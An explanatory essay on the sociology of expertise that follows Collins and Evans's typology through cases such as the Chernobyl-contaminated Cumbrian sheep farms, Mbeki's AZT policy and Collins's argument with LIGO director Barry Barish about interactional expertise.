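# Interactional expertise and meta-expertise: how people without an expert's skill judge experts, and what would carry over to AI

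## Why sociologists sorted expertise into kinds

Studies of Expertise and Experience is a research programme in the sociology of science. Its members treat expertise as something people really have, and they sort it into kinds. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, launched the programme with *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002).

Patients, jurors, voters and ministers have to decide whom to believe about drugs, reactors or vaccines. Most of them cannot do the work the answer depends on, so they can only judge the people who claim to know. Collins and Evans wanted to explain what people draw on when they make that judgment, and who besides certified scientists deserves a hearing. The problem is harder when an AI system outperforms every person in a field, because then no human practitioner can vouch for its answer.

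### Three waves

Science studies is the field that examines how scientists work and reach agreement. Collins and Evans divide its history into three "waves" and apologise for the caricature.

In the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, social analysts tried to explain the success of the sciences without questioning their basis. Scientific training entitled a person to speak with authority in one field and often in others, and decisions were made from the top down.

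The second wave began in the early 1970s, after the historian Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions. Sociologists who studied scientific disputes closely found that experiments, observations and theories were not enough to settle them, and that scientists also relied on social judgments. Steven Shapin found, for example, that scientists studying the brain in nineteenth-century Edinburgh reported features that matched their positions in local politics. Such findings weakened the claim that scientists deserve trust because they have special access to the truth.

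Collins and Evans accept those findings, and with them the case for opening technical decisions to people outside the certified elite. They call the need for this the problem of legitimacy. They object that nobody had said where the opening should stop, which they call the problem of extension. Their third wave tries to answer this by focusing on expertise instead of truth, and asks whose expertise should count and on what grounds.

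The question is urgent because politics moves faster than science, and politicians must choose their advisers while a dispute is still open. Second-wave sociologists could identify the experts only after one side had won.

Collins and Evans distinguish people with relevant specialist experience from people without it, whatever certificates either group holds. They base this on the core set, the small group of scientists (perhaps a dozen) whose work and arguments settle a disputed question. Its members hold no more degrees than other scientists, but their long experience with the problem sets them apart. If experience makes the difference inside science, Collins and Evans see no reason why it should not do so outside. By the same standard, a scientist who speaks beyond their specialty counts as an ordinary citizen.

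Sorting expertise into kinds does not always favour wider participation. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof of safety. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the damage worse if left in place. That December two American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a kerosene designed to resist fire. The airliner burned, and the newspapers declared the fuel a failure, although the crash was more severe than planned and some passengers could have escaped. Collins and Evans hold that a smaller group, including expert representatives of environmental and safety lobbies, would have judged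 both tests better than the public did. They add that television viewers seemed to find the chairman unconvincing, so viewers without technical knowledge were evidently judging him on some other basis.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The most important case in the 2002 paper began in May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the uplands of Britain. The government first said there was no health risk. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks in parts of North Wales and of Cumbria in north-west England.

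Anne Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains where the three weeks came from. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so its concentration in their meat halves about every twelve days. Officials had measured 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. Three weeks would have brought that below 500 if the lambs took in no more caesium. Scientists assumed that the soil would bind the caesium.

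Clay soil holds caesium in place, but the hills have acid, peaty soil in which it stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the lambs kept eating it. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite. The restrictions covered roughly 9,000 farms at first, and the last ended on 1 June 2012, twenty-six years after the accident.

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) uses interviews with the Cumbrian farmers to describe how officials ignored the farmers' knowledge. The clearest example is a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots of hillside and compared the sheep kept on each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers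 had given.

Although the farmers had no relevant scientific qualifications, Collins and Evans call them experts and reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. In their view, Wynne had described two groups of specialists, one without certificates, and the farmers' knowledge would have added to the scientists' knowledge without replacing it. The evidence partly supports this. On Wynne's account, the mistake about the soil came to light because contamination levels stayed high over the next two years, but the farmers could have corrected the handling of the sheep at once.

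A thought experiment separates the farmers' expertise from their rights as owners. In it, a group of London financiers buys the farms just before the accident and keeps the farmers on as managers. The financiers gain the sheep and most of the rights of ownership, but they know no more about sheep than they did before.

### Expertise as something people acquire

All this assumes that expertise is more than a title others confer. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes how people acquire it through socialisation, which means joining the social life of a field for long enough to pick up its members' language, habits and judgments and become fluent in them. Most of what newcomers pick up is tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do or judge but have not put into words, or cannot.

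Collins took the underlying idea from the philosopher Peter Winch, who argued that a group's actions and its concepts are two aspects of one thing. In Winch's example, an observer cannot make sense of what surgeons do in an operating theatre without the idea of a germ, and cannot fully grasp that idea apart from practices like these. Collins's own example is the community of physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. He spent decades among them as a sociologist.

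On this definition, expertise does not depend on truth. A person can be an expert astrologer, with a skill that an outsider could not fake among other astrologers. Experience alone is not enough either, since people do not become experts at lying in bed in the morning by doing it for years. Collins and Evans still exclude astrology from public technical decisions, because its knowledge does not connect with the sciences in question, whereas a hill farmer's knowledge of sheep connects with radiation ecology. They admit that they have very little to say about how to draw that boundary between fields.

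Collins concludes that rarity depends on circumstance and is not part of what expertise is. Some kinds of expertise are ubiquitous, meaning that nearly everyone in a society acquires them by growing up there, as with speaking one's native language. Specialist expertise belongs to smaller groups that a person has to join. The same ability can be ubiquitous in one place or time and specialist in another. Fluent English is unremarkable in England but a valuable skill in France, and driving was an esoteric skill when cars were new.

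A reviewer of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) thought that this stretched the word "expertise" too far and lost its sense of accredited standing or unusual mastery. The disagreement is partly about wording. Collins's point about driving holds under either usage, though the reviewer's is more natural in a courtroom, where accreditation matters a good deal.

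### The periodic table of expertises

The 2007 book arranged the kinds of expertise in a "periodic table", which Collins describes as an attempt to list every type that can bear on public decisions about technology. Most of the layout that follows comes from a set of reading notes, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*.

| Row | Kind | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous expertises | Everyday abilities | What people learn by growing up in a society, such as its language |
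| Dispositions | Interactive ability | Ease in talking with people from other groups |
| | Reflective ability | The habit of standing back and thinking about what one has learned |
| Specialist expertises | Beer-mat knowledge | A fact or formula one can recite but not use |
| | Popular understanding | A grasp of a field's ideas from popular books and media |
| | Primary source knowledge | Knowledge from reading technical papers without contact with the field's members |
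| | Interactional expertise | Fluency in a field's spoken language, which a person can have without being able to do its work |
| | Contributory expertise | The ability to do the work of a field and add to it |
| Meta-expertises (judging experts and their claims) | Ubiquitous discrimination | Judging experts by ordinary social knowledge, as one judges politicians or salespeople |
| | Local discrimination | Judging experts from particular knowledge of their conduct or circumstances |
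| | Technical connoisseurship | Judging skilled work one cannot do, from long familiarity with its products |
| | Downward discrimination | Judging those who know less than oneself, by the errors one can see |
| | Referred expertise | Expertise gained in one field and applied to another |
| Meta-criteria (outward signs of expertise) | Credentials | Degrees and certificates |
| | Track record | Past successes and failures |
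| | Experience | Time spent doing the work |

In the specialist row, anyone with a general education and enough patience can reach primary source knowledge, but interactional and contributory expertise both require the field's tacit knowledge, and so require contact with its members. In the last row, Collins and Evans prefer experience as a criterion, though they grant that it guarantees nothing. Judging by credentials would have excluded the sheep farmers, as would judging by track record, since they were new to the public debate.

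### Technical and political phases

In the thought experiment, the financiers and the farmers both have a legitimate say over the sheep, but on different grounds. Collins and Evans therefore split any public decision about technology into a technical phase, which concerns knowledge of the world, and a political phase, which concerns preferences and priorities. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) stress in *Expertise revisited II* that these are two aspects of one decision and need not follow one another in time.

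People earn a place in the technical phase by merit, and in the political phase by having a stake in the outcome. A survey, a vote or a solicitor can represent stakeholders. Only someone equally expert can stand in for an expert, because technical work often develops in ways nobody foresaw, and a substitute without the skill could not respond.

Politics also enters the two phases differently. It influences technical work whether scientists like it or not, as it did in Edinburgh, but Collins and Evans ask scientists to keep trying to exclude it. Shapin's study does not imply that the Edinburgh scientists should have consulted local politicians about the structure of the brain.

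In a democracy the political phase takes priority. Ministers may reject expert advice, and requiring them to follow it would be technocracy. But Collins and colleagues say that a minister who overrules the experts may not misrepresent what they said or understate how firmly they agreed.

### Who sets the question

*Social Studies of Science*, which had published the 2002 paper, published a set of critical replies in June 2003. In *Constructing Expertise*, Arie Rip (2003) objected to starting from core sets. Others, including Wynne and the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff, made the same objection. A core set forms around a question, so anyone who asks who belongs to it has already accepted that question, which the people affected may not accept.

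In Cumbria, the ministry's scientists asked how soon the caesium in lamb would fall below the limit. The farmers also wanted to know where it came from. They lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly Windscale, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills and the authorities had concealed much about it. Nobody had measured the uplands before Chernobyl. Wynne himself attributes the farmers' distrust much more to this history and the threat to their identity as a community than to who knew most about sheep. Wynne (2008) later wrote that Collins and Evans had misread his work, and asked whether such disputes are about knowledge and expertise at all, or about concerns and meanings.

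Jasanoff, who joined the exchange with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), had previously studied American courts. In that research, she argued that legal proceedings at their best expose the social commitments underlying technical testimony, and that final power over technology policy belongs to citizens. If such commitments already shape the questions experts are asked, classifying the experts afterward will not reveal them.

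The American Scientist reviewer wrote that the typology works where one specialty is plainly relevant, and much less well where several compete. The reviewer's example was the lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that plaintiffs blamed for birth defects. Judges had to decide which of epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooling of earlier studies should count. Collins and Evans had admitted that they had little to say about this boundary between fields.

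Collins and Evans answered their critics in the same issue, in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003). Their fullest answer on framing came in a 2016 paper with Martin Weinel, which separates two acts that the word "framing" runs together. In political framing, ordinary politics sets the question and its priority. In technical formulation, experts decide which kinds of expertise the question calls for. On this reading, the scientists in Cumbria failed at formulation. They thought their problem was the half-lives of isotopes and their behaviour in soil and vegetation, but it was closer to the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture. Formulating it that way would have brought the farmers in.

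The distinction answers the charge that Collins and Evans let scientists choose the question, but it is less helpful in deciding who should formulate it. Collins and colleagues concede that neither experts nor the public and politicians can always be relied on, and that outsiders sometimes need political force to get a problem reformulated. They propose a panel of practitioners from the relevant field and social scientists who understand expertise. But the dispute was about which field was relevant, and a panel drawn from radiation science in 1986 might well have left the farmers out again.

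The way the restrictions ended makes the line between the two acts look even less clear. Farmers, their unions and the livestock trade kept asking how long the controls would last, and around 2010 the Food Standards Agency switched from asking whether each sheep exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram to asking what dose of radiation people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive. According to Nisbet, the dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a customary reference level of 1. Choosing dose over a fixed limit was both a technical decision and a decision about how much risk to accept.

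## Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding and primary source knowledge

Most people who follow a dispute like the one over Cumbrian lamb have never farmed a hill or measured caesium, and know about it from reading. Collins and Evans sort such knowledge into three levels that differ in how much people can do with them.

Beer-mat knowledge is knowledge a person can recite but not use. It is named after the cardboard coasters in pubs, and Physics World's *spot the physicist*, a review of *Rethinking Expertise*, compares it to what people need for a pub quiz. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* use the rule for the chess bishop as an example. Someone who knows only that the bishop moves diagonally can answer a quiz question and could catch a player moving the piece straight ahead, but cannot play chess or tell a strong move from a weak one.

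Popular understanding goes further than beer-mat knowledge. A reader of a good popular book on infection knows that antibiotics act on bacteria and that a virus causes the common cold. The reader can therefore decide not to ask for antibiotics for a cold, and doubt anyone who recommends them. Such reasoning works when the science is settled. When specialists disagree, popular accounts tend to leave out the disagreement or present only one side, and their readers cannot tell which has happened.

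Primary source knowledge comes from reading technical papers. Someone who works through the published trials of a drug, without ever meeting the researchers, can report the doses and side effects, notice that two trials conflict, and check whether a conclusion follows from the reported figures. Such a reader may know more of the numbers on a rare disease than a family doctor, but cannot judge from the papers whether specialists believe them.

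### What reading leaves out

All three levels depend on ubiquitous abilities such as reading, so Collins and Evans think "levels of knowledge" describes them better than "expertise".

This is easier to accept for medicine than for physics, because the mathematics needed to follow a page of general relativity is hardly ubiquitous. But Collins and Evans draw their line at contact with the specialty, and a mathematician could follow the page without ever having spoken to a gravitational wave physicist.

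Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, argues that contact with scientists matters even when the results are in print, because science is mainly an oral culture. After a result is published, other scientists still have to read it and believe it, and they settle much of that in conversation at conferences and workshops. They also know which laboratories and co-authors have a good reputation, and which methods their colleagues accept. An outsider can understand every sentence of a paper without knowing any of this.

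The volume of publication makes it worse. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) counts 340,210 neuroscience papers between 2006 and 2015, more than anyone could read, and argues that search engines can find papers but cannot judge their quality, so scientists rely on pointers from colleagues. Consistent with this, researchers surveyed in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) knew a paper they had cited best, and were most influenced by it, when they knew its author personally, had heard a talk about it or had received it from a colleague. The survey cannot show that personal contact caused the influence, since researchers may also get to know people whose work they already admire.

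### Joseph Weber's 1996 paper

Joseph Weber started the search for gravitational waves with detectors on Earth. His detectors were large aluminium cylinders that he expected to ring very faintly when a wave passed. He announced detections from 1969 onwards, but by about 1975 nearly all specialists had stopped believing them.

In 1996 Weber and B. Radak published a paper in the Italian physics journal *Il Nuovo Cimento* comparing the pulses that one of the cylinders had recorded in 1991 and 1992 with 80 gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of high-energy radiation from space, that a NASA satellite had catalogued (*Multimessenger Research before GW170817*, 2019). A real match would have deserved a Nobel Prize, according to Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (2017). In the late 1990s Collins asked gravitational wave physicists about the paper and could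 not find one who had read it.

An outsider would have found no warning sign in the text of Weber's paper. To test this, Collins and colleagues ran the paper through the automatic filter of arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before publication. The filter compares a paper's vocabulary with that of existing research communities, and then compares its writing style. It did not flag Weber's paper, although it catches most of the papers that human moderators reject. Between July 2014 and July 2015 the moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filter had flagged 88 per cent of the rejected papers that it could process.

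The filter also found nothing cranky in a 1989 paper by Weber's Italian allies, who reported that detectors in Rome and Maryland had both responded to an exploding star. Specialists did not believe it, partly because of who had made the measurements. An outsider with only popular understanding would also have had reason to doubt it, because the reported signal implied that the explosion had turned 2,400 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves, and the star had weighed only about twenty Suns.

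Physicists can be outsiders too. Luis Reyes-Galindo, a co-author of the 2017 note, had earlier co-written a paper that relied on a 1978 article about the pressure exerted by sound. The article had appeared in a leading acoustics journal and been cited often, and his senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, approved the choice. A referee objected that the article belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might restart the quarrel. This is one referee's opinion, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that an outsider may learn little about an article's standing in its field from its journal and citation count.

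Citation counts are a poor guide to whether a paper is sound. By August 2015 the retracted 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism had 2,142 citations on Google Scholar, more than thirty of them from that year. About 11 per cent of published papers in theoretical high-energy physics had no citations except from their own authors, and most of those papers were presumably sound but uninteresting.

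Collins and Reyes-Galindo chose the four papers because they already knew that specialists dismissed them, so the test shows that such papers exist but not how common they are. A filter that looks at words and style also does less than a determined reader, who could have looked up Weber's name and found the story of his earlier claims. But the test does establish that a reader who has only the paper has no reason to look further.

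Collins and colleagues take no position on whether the physicists were right to ignore the paper. The 2019 review defends Weber's method in this paper as irreproachable and notes that several groups later used the same procedure. Its author suspects that physicists neglected the paper because of Weber's earlier quarrels. A later survey, *Selected topics on* (2025), agrees with the majority about the detections themselves. It attributes them to faulty statistics applied to the cylinders' thermal noise, and reports that three much colder detectors found no such signals between 1996 and 2013.

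### Thabo Mbeki and AZT

AZT is an antiretroviral drug used against HIV, and a short course during pregnancy makes a woman less likely to pass the virus to her baby. From October 1998 the South African government refused to provide it for this purpose, citing the cost.

On 28 October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave another reason, telling the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature described the drug as a danger to health. He urged members to read that literature on the internet so that everyone could start from the same information. He also mentioned lawsuits over AZT in three countries, but Weinel says this argument turned out to be wrong, and Mbeki did not repeat it. The following May he told a panel of advisers that he had read the papers with dictionaries around him and phoned the health minister when he was stuck on a word.

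Much of what he read was in the scientific literature, and some of the scientists who wrote it had once been leaders in their fields. But Collins reports in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that by the end of the 1990s mainstream specialists hardly disagreed about short courses of treatment for pregnant women. What argument there had been was about long-term treatment. The remaining critics were publishing in fringe journals, and to a reader on the internet their papers looked like one side of an ongoing debate.

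Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, concludes that Mbeki had primary source knowledge at best. Weinel does not think it matters whether Mbeki found the papers himself, as people often assume, or received them from campaigners. But the source of his knowledge does affect how well the case fits the theory, because Mbeki did not only read. He also had contact with scientists, though ones whom the specialists on antiretroviral drugs did not take seriously. POZ's *An International Incident* reports that in January 2000 he telephoned and faxed questions to David Rasnick, a Californian biochemist who rejected the mainstream account of AIDS. According to the BMJ news report *Thabo Mbeki fuels AIDS controversy*, Rasnick said on South African radio that the president had asked for his support.

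His advisory panel had the same bias. About 16 of its 33 members were dissidents, who denied that HIV causes AIDS or that the drugs help. A leading South African scientist told Weinel that those 16 were more or less all the dissidents there were, while the other members were a small sample of the mainstream. The panel would have made the field seem evenly divided to a newcomer.

Weinel cites an estimate that the delay led to about 35,000 avoidable HIV infections among babies between 2000 and 2005. Collins and colleagues mention a figure of 10,000 avoidable deaths. A misreading of the literature does not account for all of this harm. In his thesis, Weinel reckons that local projects could have begun in October 1998, but the government agreed to use an antiretroviral drug only in August 2000, almost 22 months later. In February 2000 the country's drug regulator reported that it had found no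 serious disagreement among experts about AZT's safety. Weinel attributes only the six months after that report to the government's misrepresentation of expert advice. Throughout the 22 months the government also said that a national programme was unaffordable, which he regards as a legitimate political reason. He concludes that the fundamental problems were political.

Relying on published papers explains Mbeki's mistake only until the regulator reported in February. Before then, he took published disagreement for current disagreement, as the theory predicts. The regulator then told him what he could not learn from the papers, but he kept his view. Better access to specialists does little for someone who is looking for support for a view he already holds, and Weinel notes good evidence that senior members of the government, including Mbeki, disliked antiretroviral drugs.

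### What reading and searching do to confidence

Unlike historical cases, experiments can separate the effect of reading from the reader's motives. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave people without specialist training real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After the popular articles, readers agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own verdicts and were less inclined to think they needed an expert's help. The researchers call this the easiness effect. It concerns popular understanding, and it suggests that a technical paper at least leaves readers aware that the subject is difficult, though that did not deter Mbeki, who read with dictionaries.

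Searching for more information can make people's judgements worse. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments with recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also rated. They encouraged some participants to search online before judging an article and left others to judge it unaided. In the first experiment, the searchers were about 19 per cent more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. A browser extension recorded the search results, and the effect was concentrated among people who had received low-quality ones. A search on a new false story may find little else, because some sites repeat the story before others correct it. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from obscure outlets. It raised their trust in whatever the results seemed to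 confirm, much as the dissidents' papers seemed to confirm one another.

Chatbots remove the work of going through search results. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who used summaries felt they had learned less deeply, and they put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter and less original, and other people were less willing to follow it. This held even when both groups had seen the same core facts.

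Scharrer's readers became more confident after an easy text, whereas people who used chatbot summaries reported shallower knowledge, so they were at least partly aware of what they had missed. Neither study measured whether people could tell a respected specialist from a marginal one, which Mbeki failed to do. The results are still indirectly relevant, because a reader who feels no need for an expert will not ask one which papers to take seriously.

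### Readers who judged well

Reading alone can sometimes be a sound basis for technical judgment. The best-known evidence comes from American AIDS activists of the late 1980s, whose story the sociologist Steven Epstein told in *Impure Science* (1996). Many of them had no scientific training, but they taught themselves virology and the statistics of drug trials, and then criticised the trials' design. Researchers wanted strict entry rules and a comparison group on placebo. The activists replied that desperate patients would lie to get into such trials and share their pills, which would spoil the data. Several leading researchers came to agree, and activists gained seats on the committees that planned government trials.

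They did begin by reading. But they also knew from their own community how patients behaved in trials, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew how sheep behave behind fences. They went to the field's conferences, argued with its scientists and found some who were willing to teach them, until they could hold their own in technical discussion. Collins accepts that people like these contribute to the technical side of a dispute, but calls them experts by experience and regards such cases as exceptions that need explaining. That is fair, but it makes the claim about reading hard to refute, because anyone who judges well will usually have talked to someone in the field.

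A harder test would be a reader who had no such contact and still judged correctly which side of a dispute specialists took seriously. In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, Weinel (2008) proposes checking whether specialists are still arguing about a claim, and says that a systematic review, which surveys all the studies on a question, could show this. If so, outsiders can sometimes find the field's judgment in print, provided that insiders have written it down. A member of the South African parliament in 1999 who ignored individual papers and looked for reviews or official treatment guidelines could have judged AZT correctly without meeting a virologist. That reader would have relied on the reviewers' judgment of the literature, and would still have needed a way to tell a sound review from one by the dissidents.

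## Contributory and interactional expertise

The two remaining kinds of specialist expertise are contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, and interactional expertise, fluency in the field's spoken language, with or without that ability. A physicist who builds gravitational wave detectors has both. A sociologist who has talked with such physicists for ten years, and can join their arguments but not run their experiments, has only interactional expertise.

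### What counts as a contribution

Someone can be useful to a field without being a contributory expert in it. Collins and colleagues give the example of a driver who delivers heating fuel to a laboratory. The laboratory could not run without the fuel, but the driver and the scientists don't need to know anything about each other's specialist work.

The line is less obvious among people who work in the laboratory. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) draws on Duarte's fieldwork among scientists who reconstruct past climates. Technicians wash sediment cores and prepare samples for measurement, which they can do without understanding the theory. Interpreting the measurements takes detailed knowledge of the Earth's history and of how the data were produced. Only people who contribute to the interpretation become authors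 of the papers.

### From interesting conversation to fluency

The 2002 paper based its definition of interactional expertise on sociologists' own fieldwork. A sociologist starts studying a science with no expertise in it and, with effort, may learn enough to "interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis", but will rarely learn enough to contribute to it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) explain that they chose this wording to persuade colleagues who doubted that expertise was real. They hoped these sociologists would change their minds if they thought about how hard they had worked to understand a science.

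Collins and Evans already had a practical use for the term "interactional expertise" in 2002. They credited the Cumbrian sheep farmers with contributory expertise but did not expect them to speak the language of radiation science. Only one side has to learn the other's language to combine two bodies of knowledge. Collins and Evans thought the government scientists should have learned enough about sheep farming to understand what the farmers told them.

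Collins developed the idea behind interactional expertise before it had that name, while arguing with philosophers in the mid-1990s about whether a computer would need a body to be intelligent. He claimed that a group's language grows out of what its members do, but that an individual can learn the language without doing those things. Collins and Evans now call this the separation principle.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a practice language, which is a language that grows up around a particular set of practices, such as tennis or gravitational wave physics. The language of tennis would not have developed if nobody had played, but one person who never played could learn it from years of talk with players. That person could then understand the game as players do, at least so far as conversation can test. Fluency takes much more than vocabulary and grammar, because speakers also need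 tacit knowledge of what makes sense to say. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, therefore placed interactional expertise between knowledge that people can state formally and bodily skills.

*Rethinking Expertise* (Collins and Evans, 2007) defines interactional expertise as expertise in a specialism's language without expertise in its practice. The book also proposes a bolder conjecture, which the definition does not depend on. This strong interactional hypothesis holds that talk alone can in principle make someone a practitioner's equal in any test conducted only in language.

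*A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (Plaisance and Kennedy, 2014) summarises the book's account of how someone becomes fluent. A newcomer begins by asking interview questions, then moves on to discussion and finally to ordinary conversation. Practitioners start to take the newcomer's criticisms seriously and become interested in what the newcomer has learned from their colleagues. Collins estimated in 2004 that this takes months or years. He had spent nearly a decade among gravitational wave physicists before he was formally tested.

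He also says that he became fluent without the mathematics. According to an abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*, a list of the group's work, he examined whether this was possible by reading a passage of physics before and after working through its equations, and by asking physicists how far they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that physics needs mathematics but that not every physicist has to be good at it, because physicists divide the labour. The evidence is informal, and he judged his own understanding of the passage.

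### The argument with Barry Barish

The name "interactional expertise" came from Collins's fieldwork. In the late 1990s he noticed that his technical conversations with physicists were like the ones they had with one another. The most detailed example is a heated argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational wave detectors.

Each LIGO detector is an interferometer, which splits a laser beam between two arms with mirrors at their ends. The returning light reveals tiny changes in the arms' lengths. Noise is anything other than a gravitational wave that disturbs the mirrors or the light. LIGO's scientists had studied noise on a prototype with 40-metre arms, but Bob Spero, a disaffected member of the project, thought they had not learned enough from it. Collins put Spero's case to Barish, arguing that nobody could confidently build machines costing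 $100 million without more fundamental research on noise.

Barish answered that the prototype could already sense movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, the figure he had asked for in LIGO. A gravitational wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length. Arms a hundred times as long would therefore make the detector a hundred times as sensitive with no further reduction in noise, and Barish called that step engineering. He accepted that the noise might be off by a factor of two, but not by a factor of twenty.

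In his notes on the transcript, Collins stops here and asks readers to work out what he said next. Barish's point looks decisive, because if extra length was enough, the physicists had nothing more to learn from the prototype. Collins tells readers who can think of a reply that they may have as much interactional expertise as he had, in which case his years with the physicists may not have been necessary. Readers who cannot are meant to notice that they can follow a clear explanation without being able to continue the argument.

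Collins asked whether the prototype had been power-recycled. Power recycling increases the light circulating in the interferometer by sending back light that would otherwise escape. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO needed power recycling if the extra length was sufficient. Barish explained that the larger instrument needed more light to reach its limit for shot noise, the random fluctuation caused by light arriving as separate photons.

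So LIGO would differ from the prototype in more than length. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration, and Barish replied, "Of course." He also agreed that power recycling might introduce noise that did not appear on his graph. But he called it technical noise, not fundamental noise. Technical noise comes from how well the instrument bounces the light around, and removing it takes dull, hard work. Collins objected that Robbie Vogt, the previous director, had reported unexpected noise every time the configuration changed. Barish said this was technical noise too.

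Barish had conceded that longer arms were only part of the answer, but he still held that no unknown fundamental noise stood in the way. The exchange is good evidence that Collins could find the weak point in an expert's argument during the discussion. It is weaker evidence that he found it unaided, because he was arguing from Spero's case and already knew Vogt's opinion.

Collins did not think that arguing well gave him any say over the detectors. In *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 book about the field, he wrote that "nothing turns on what I think". Barish had to act on his own judgment and take responsibility for it. Like other decision makers, Barish and his colleagues had already allowed for their uncertainties and accepted that they might be wrong. Collins and Evans stress that the reason Collins had no say is sociological and has nothing to do with how much he knew. Collins had less success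 when he later tried to work out principles for analysing the detectors' data. The attempt led to another heated argument with the physicists, and the 2015 paper calls the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

He did imagine an exception, in which strong gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. Specialists had already rejected the claims to have detected such waves, and Collins and Evans do not think the specialists should change their minds because lives were at stake. But someone fluent in the field and less committed to its conclusions might persuade them to describe their remaining doubts differently to politicians, because a doubt too small to justify more physics research might still justify caution about public health.

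### Special and ubiquitous interactional expertise

Contributory experts also have interactional expertise in their own field, although the 2002 list of no expertise, interactional expertise and contributory expertise gives them as separate categories. They are fluent in the field's language because that fluency guides them as they learn the work. Some practitioners are poor at reflecting on what they do or at talking to outsiders, and Collins and Evans describe their interactional expertise as latent.

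They have since concluded that interactional expertise is the larger part of nearly all expertise. Someone who designs mirrors for a detector cannot do the jobs of the colleagues who build the lasers and write the software, but must understand those jobs well enough to make the mirrors work with the lasers and software. That understanding comes mostly from talking with those colleagues. Specialists who deliver something routine, such as the fuel driver, can manage without it.

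If nearly every expert is an interactional expert, people like Collins need a separate name. The 2015 paper therefore uses the term in three senses:

| Term | Who has it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional expertise | Anyone who can talk a practice language | Practitioners, and outsiders who have become fluent |
| Special interactional expertise | People with no contributory expertise in a field who make a particular effort to learn its language | Sociologists of science, high-level journalists, sports coaches who never played |
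| Ubiquitous interactional expertise | Members of the general population who come to understand another group's life through routine contact | Men and women, who understand much of each other's lives without sharing every practice |

Rodrigo Ribeiro gives an example of the special kind in an abstract on Cardiff University's list. He studied three interpreters between Japanese and Portuguese who had spent more than thirty years helping a steel company in Japan transfer technology to one in Brazil. Their job required them to talk fluently about steel-making. But they also spent much of their time near the machinery, which Ribeiro thinks made the language easier to learn, so it is hard to say how much of it they learned through talk alone.

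The ubiquitous kind broadens the concept considerably. Collins and Evans suggest that it helps hold whole societies together, because without it, groups that live differently could coordinate their lives only by following strict rules. To keep interactional expertise from meaning no more than language, they restrict it to cases where talk gives people a practical understanding of something they do not do. They admit that they cannot draw an exact line between the special and ubiquitous kinds, and are unsure where to place what blind people know about the sighted world.

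### How strict the definition should be

Some critics have found the definition too loose, and others too strict. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) thought it was too loose because it put activists, journalists, critics and some science administrators on the same level as sociologists who had studied a field.

Plaisance and Kennedy think the definition of interactional expertise became too strict. They object mainly to the imitation game, a test in which a judge from a group questions a member and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. In their view, Collins and Evans came to treat passing this test as the mark of interactional expertise. Plaisance and Kennedy want to return to the 2002 wording, which would include people who can talk productively with practitioners but would never be mistaken for them.

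Their reason is that scientists often overlook people with relevant knowledge because they lack the usual training, and a broad concept would help scientists recognise them. They also value outsiders for bringing perspectives that a field lacks, which is a reason not to require outsiders to sound like insiders. *Interactional Expertise*, a page from Plaisance's CoLab research group at the University of Waterloo, says that failing to sound like a traditional expert can even help make knowledge more objective.

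Collins and Evans reply that they never made the imitation game a requirement. Most of their experiments compare the pass rates of whole groups, which doesn't show whether any one person has interactional expertise. They also say that the 2002 wording was never meant to show who should have a say in technical questions. They worry that a broad definition would let people claim expertise just by using the term, a result they call "interactional expertise lite".

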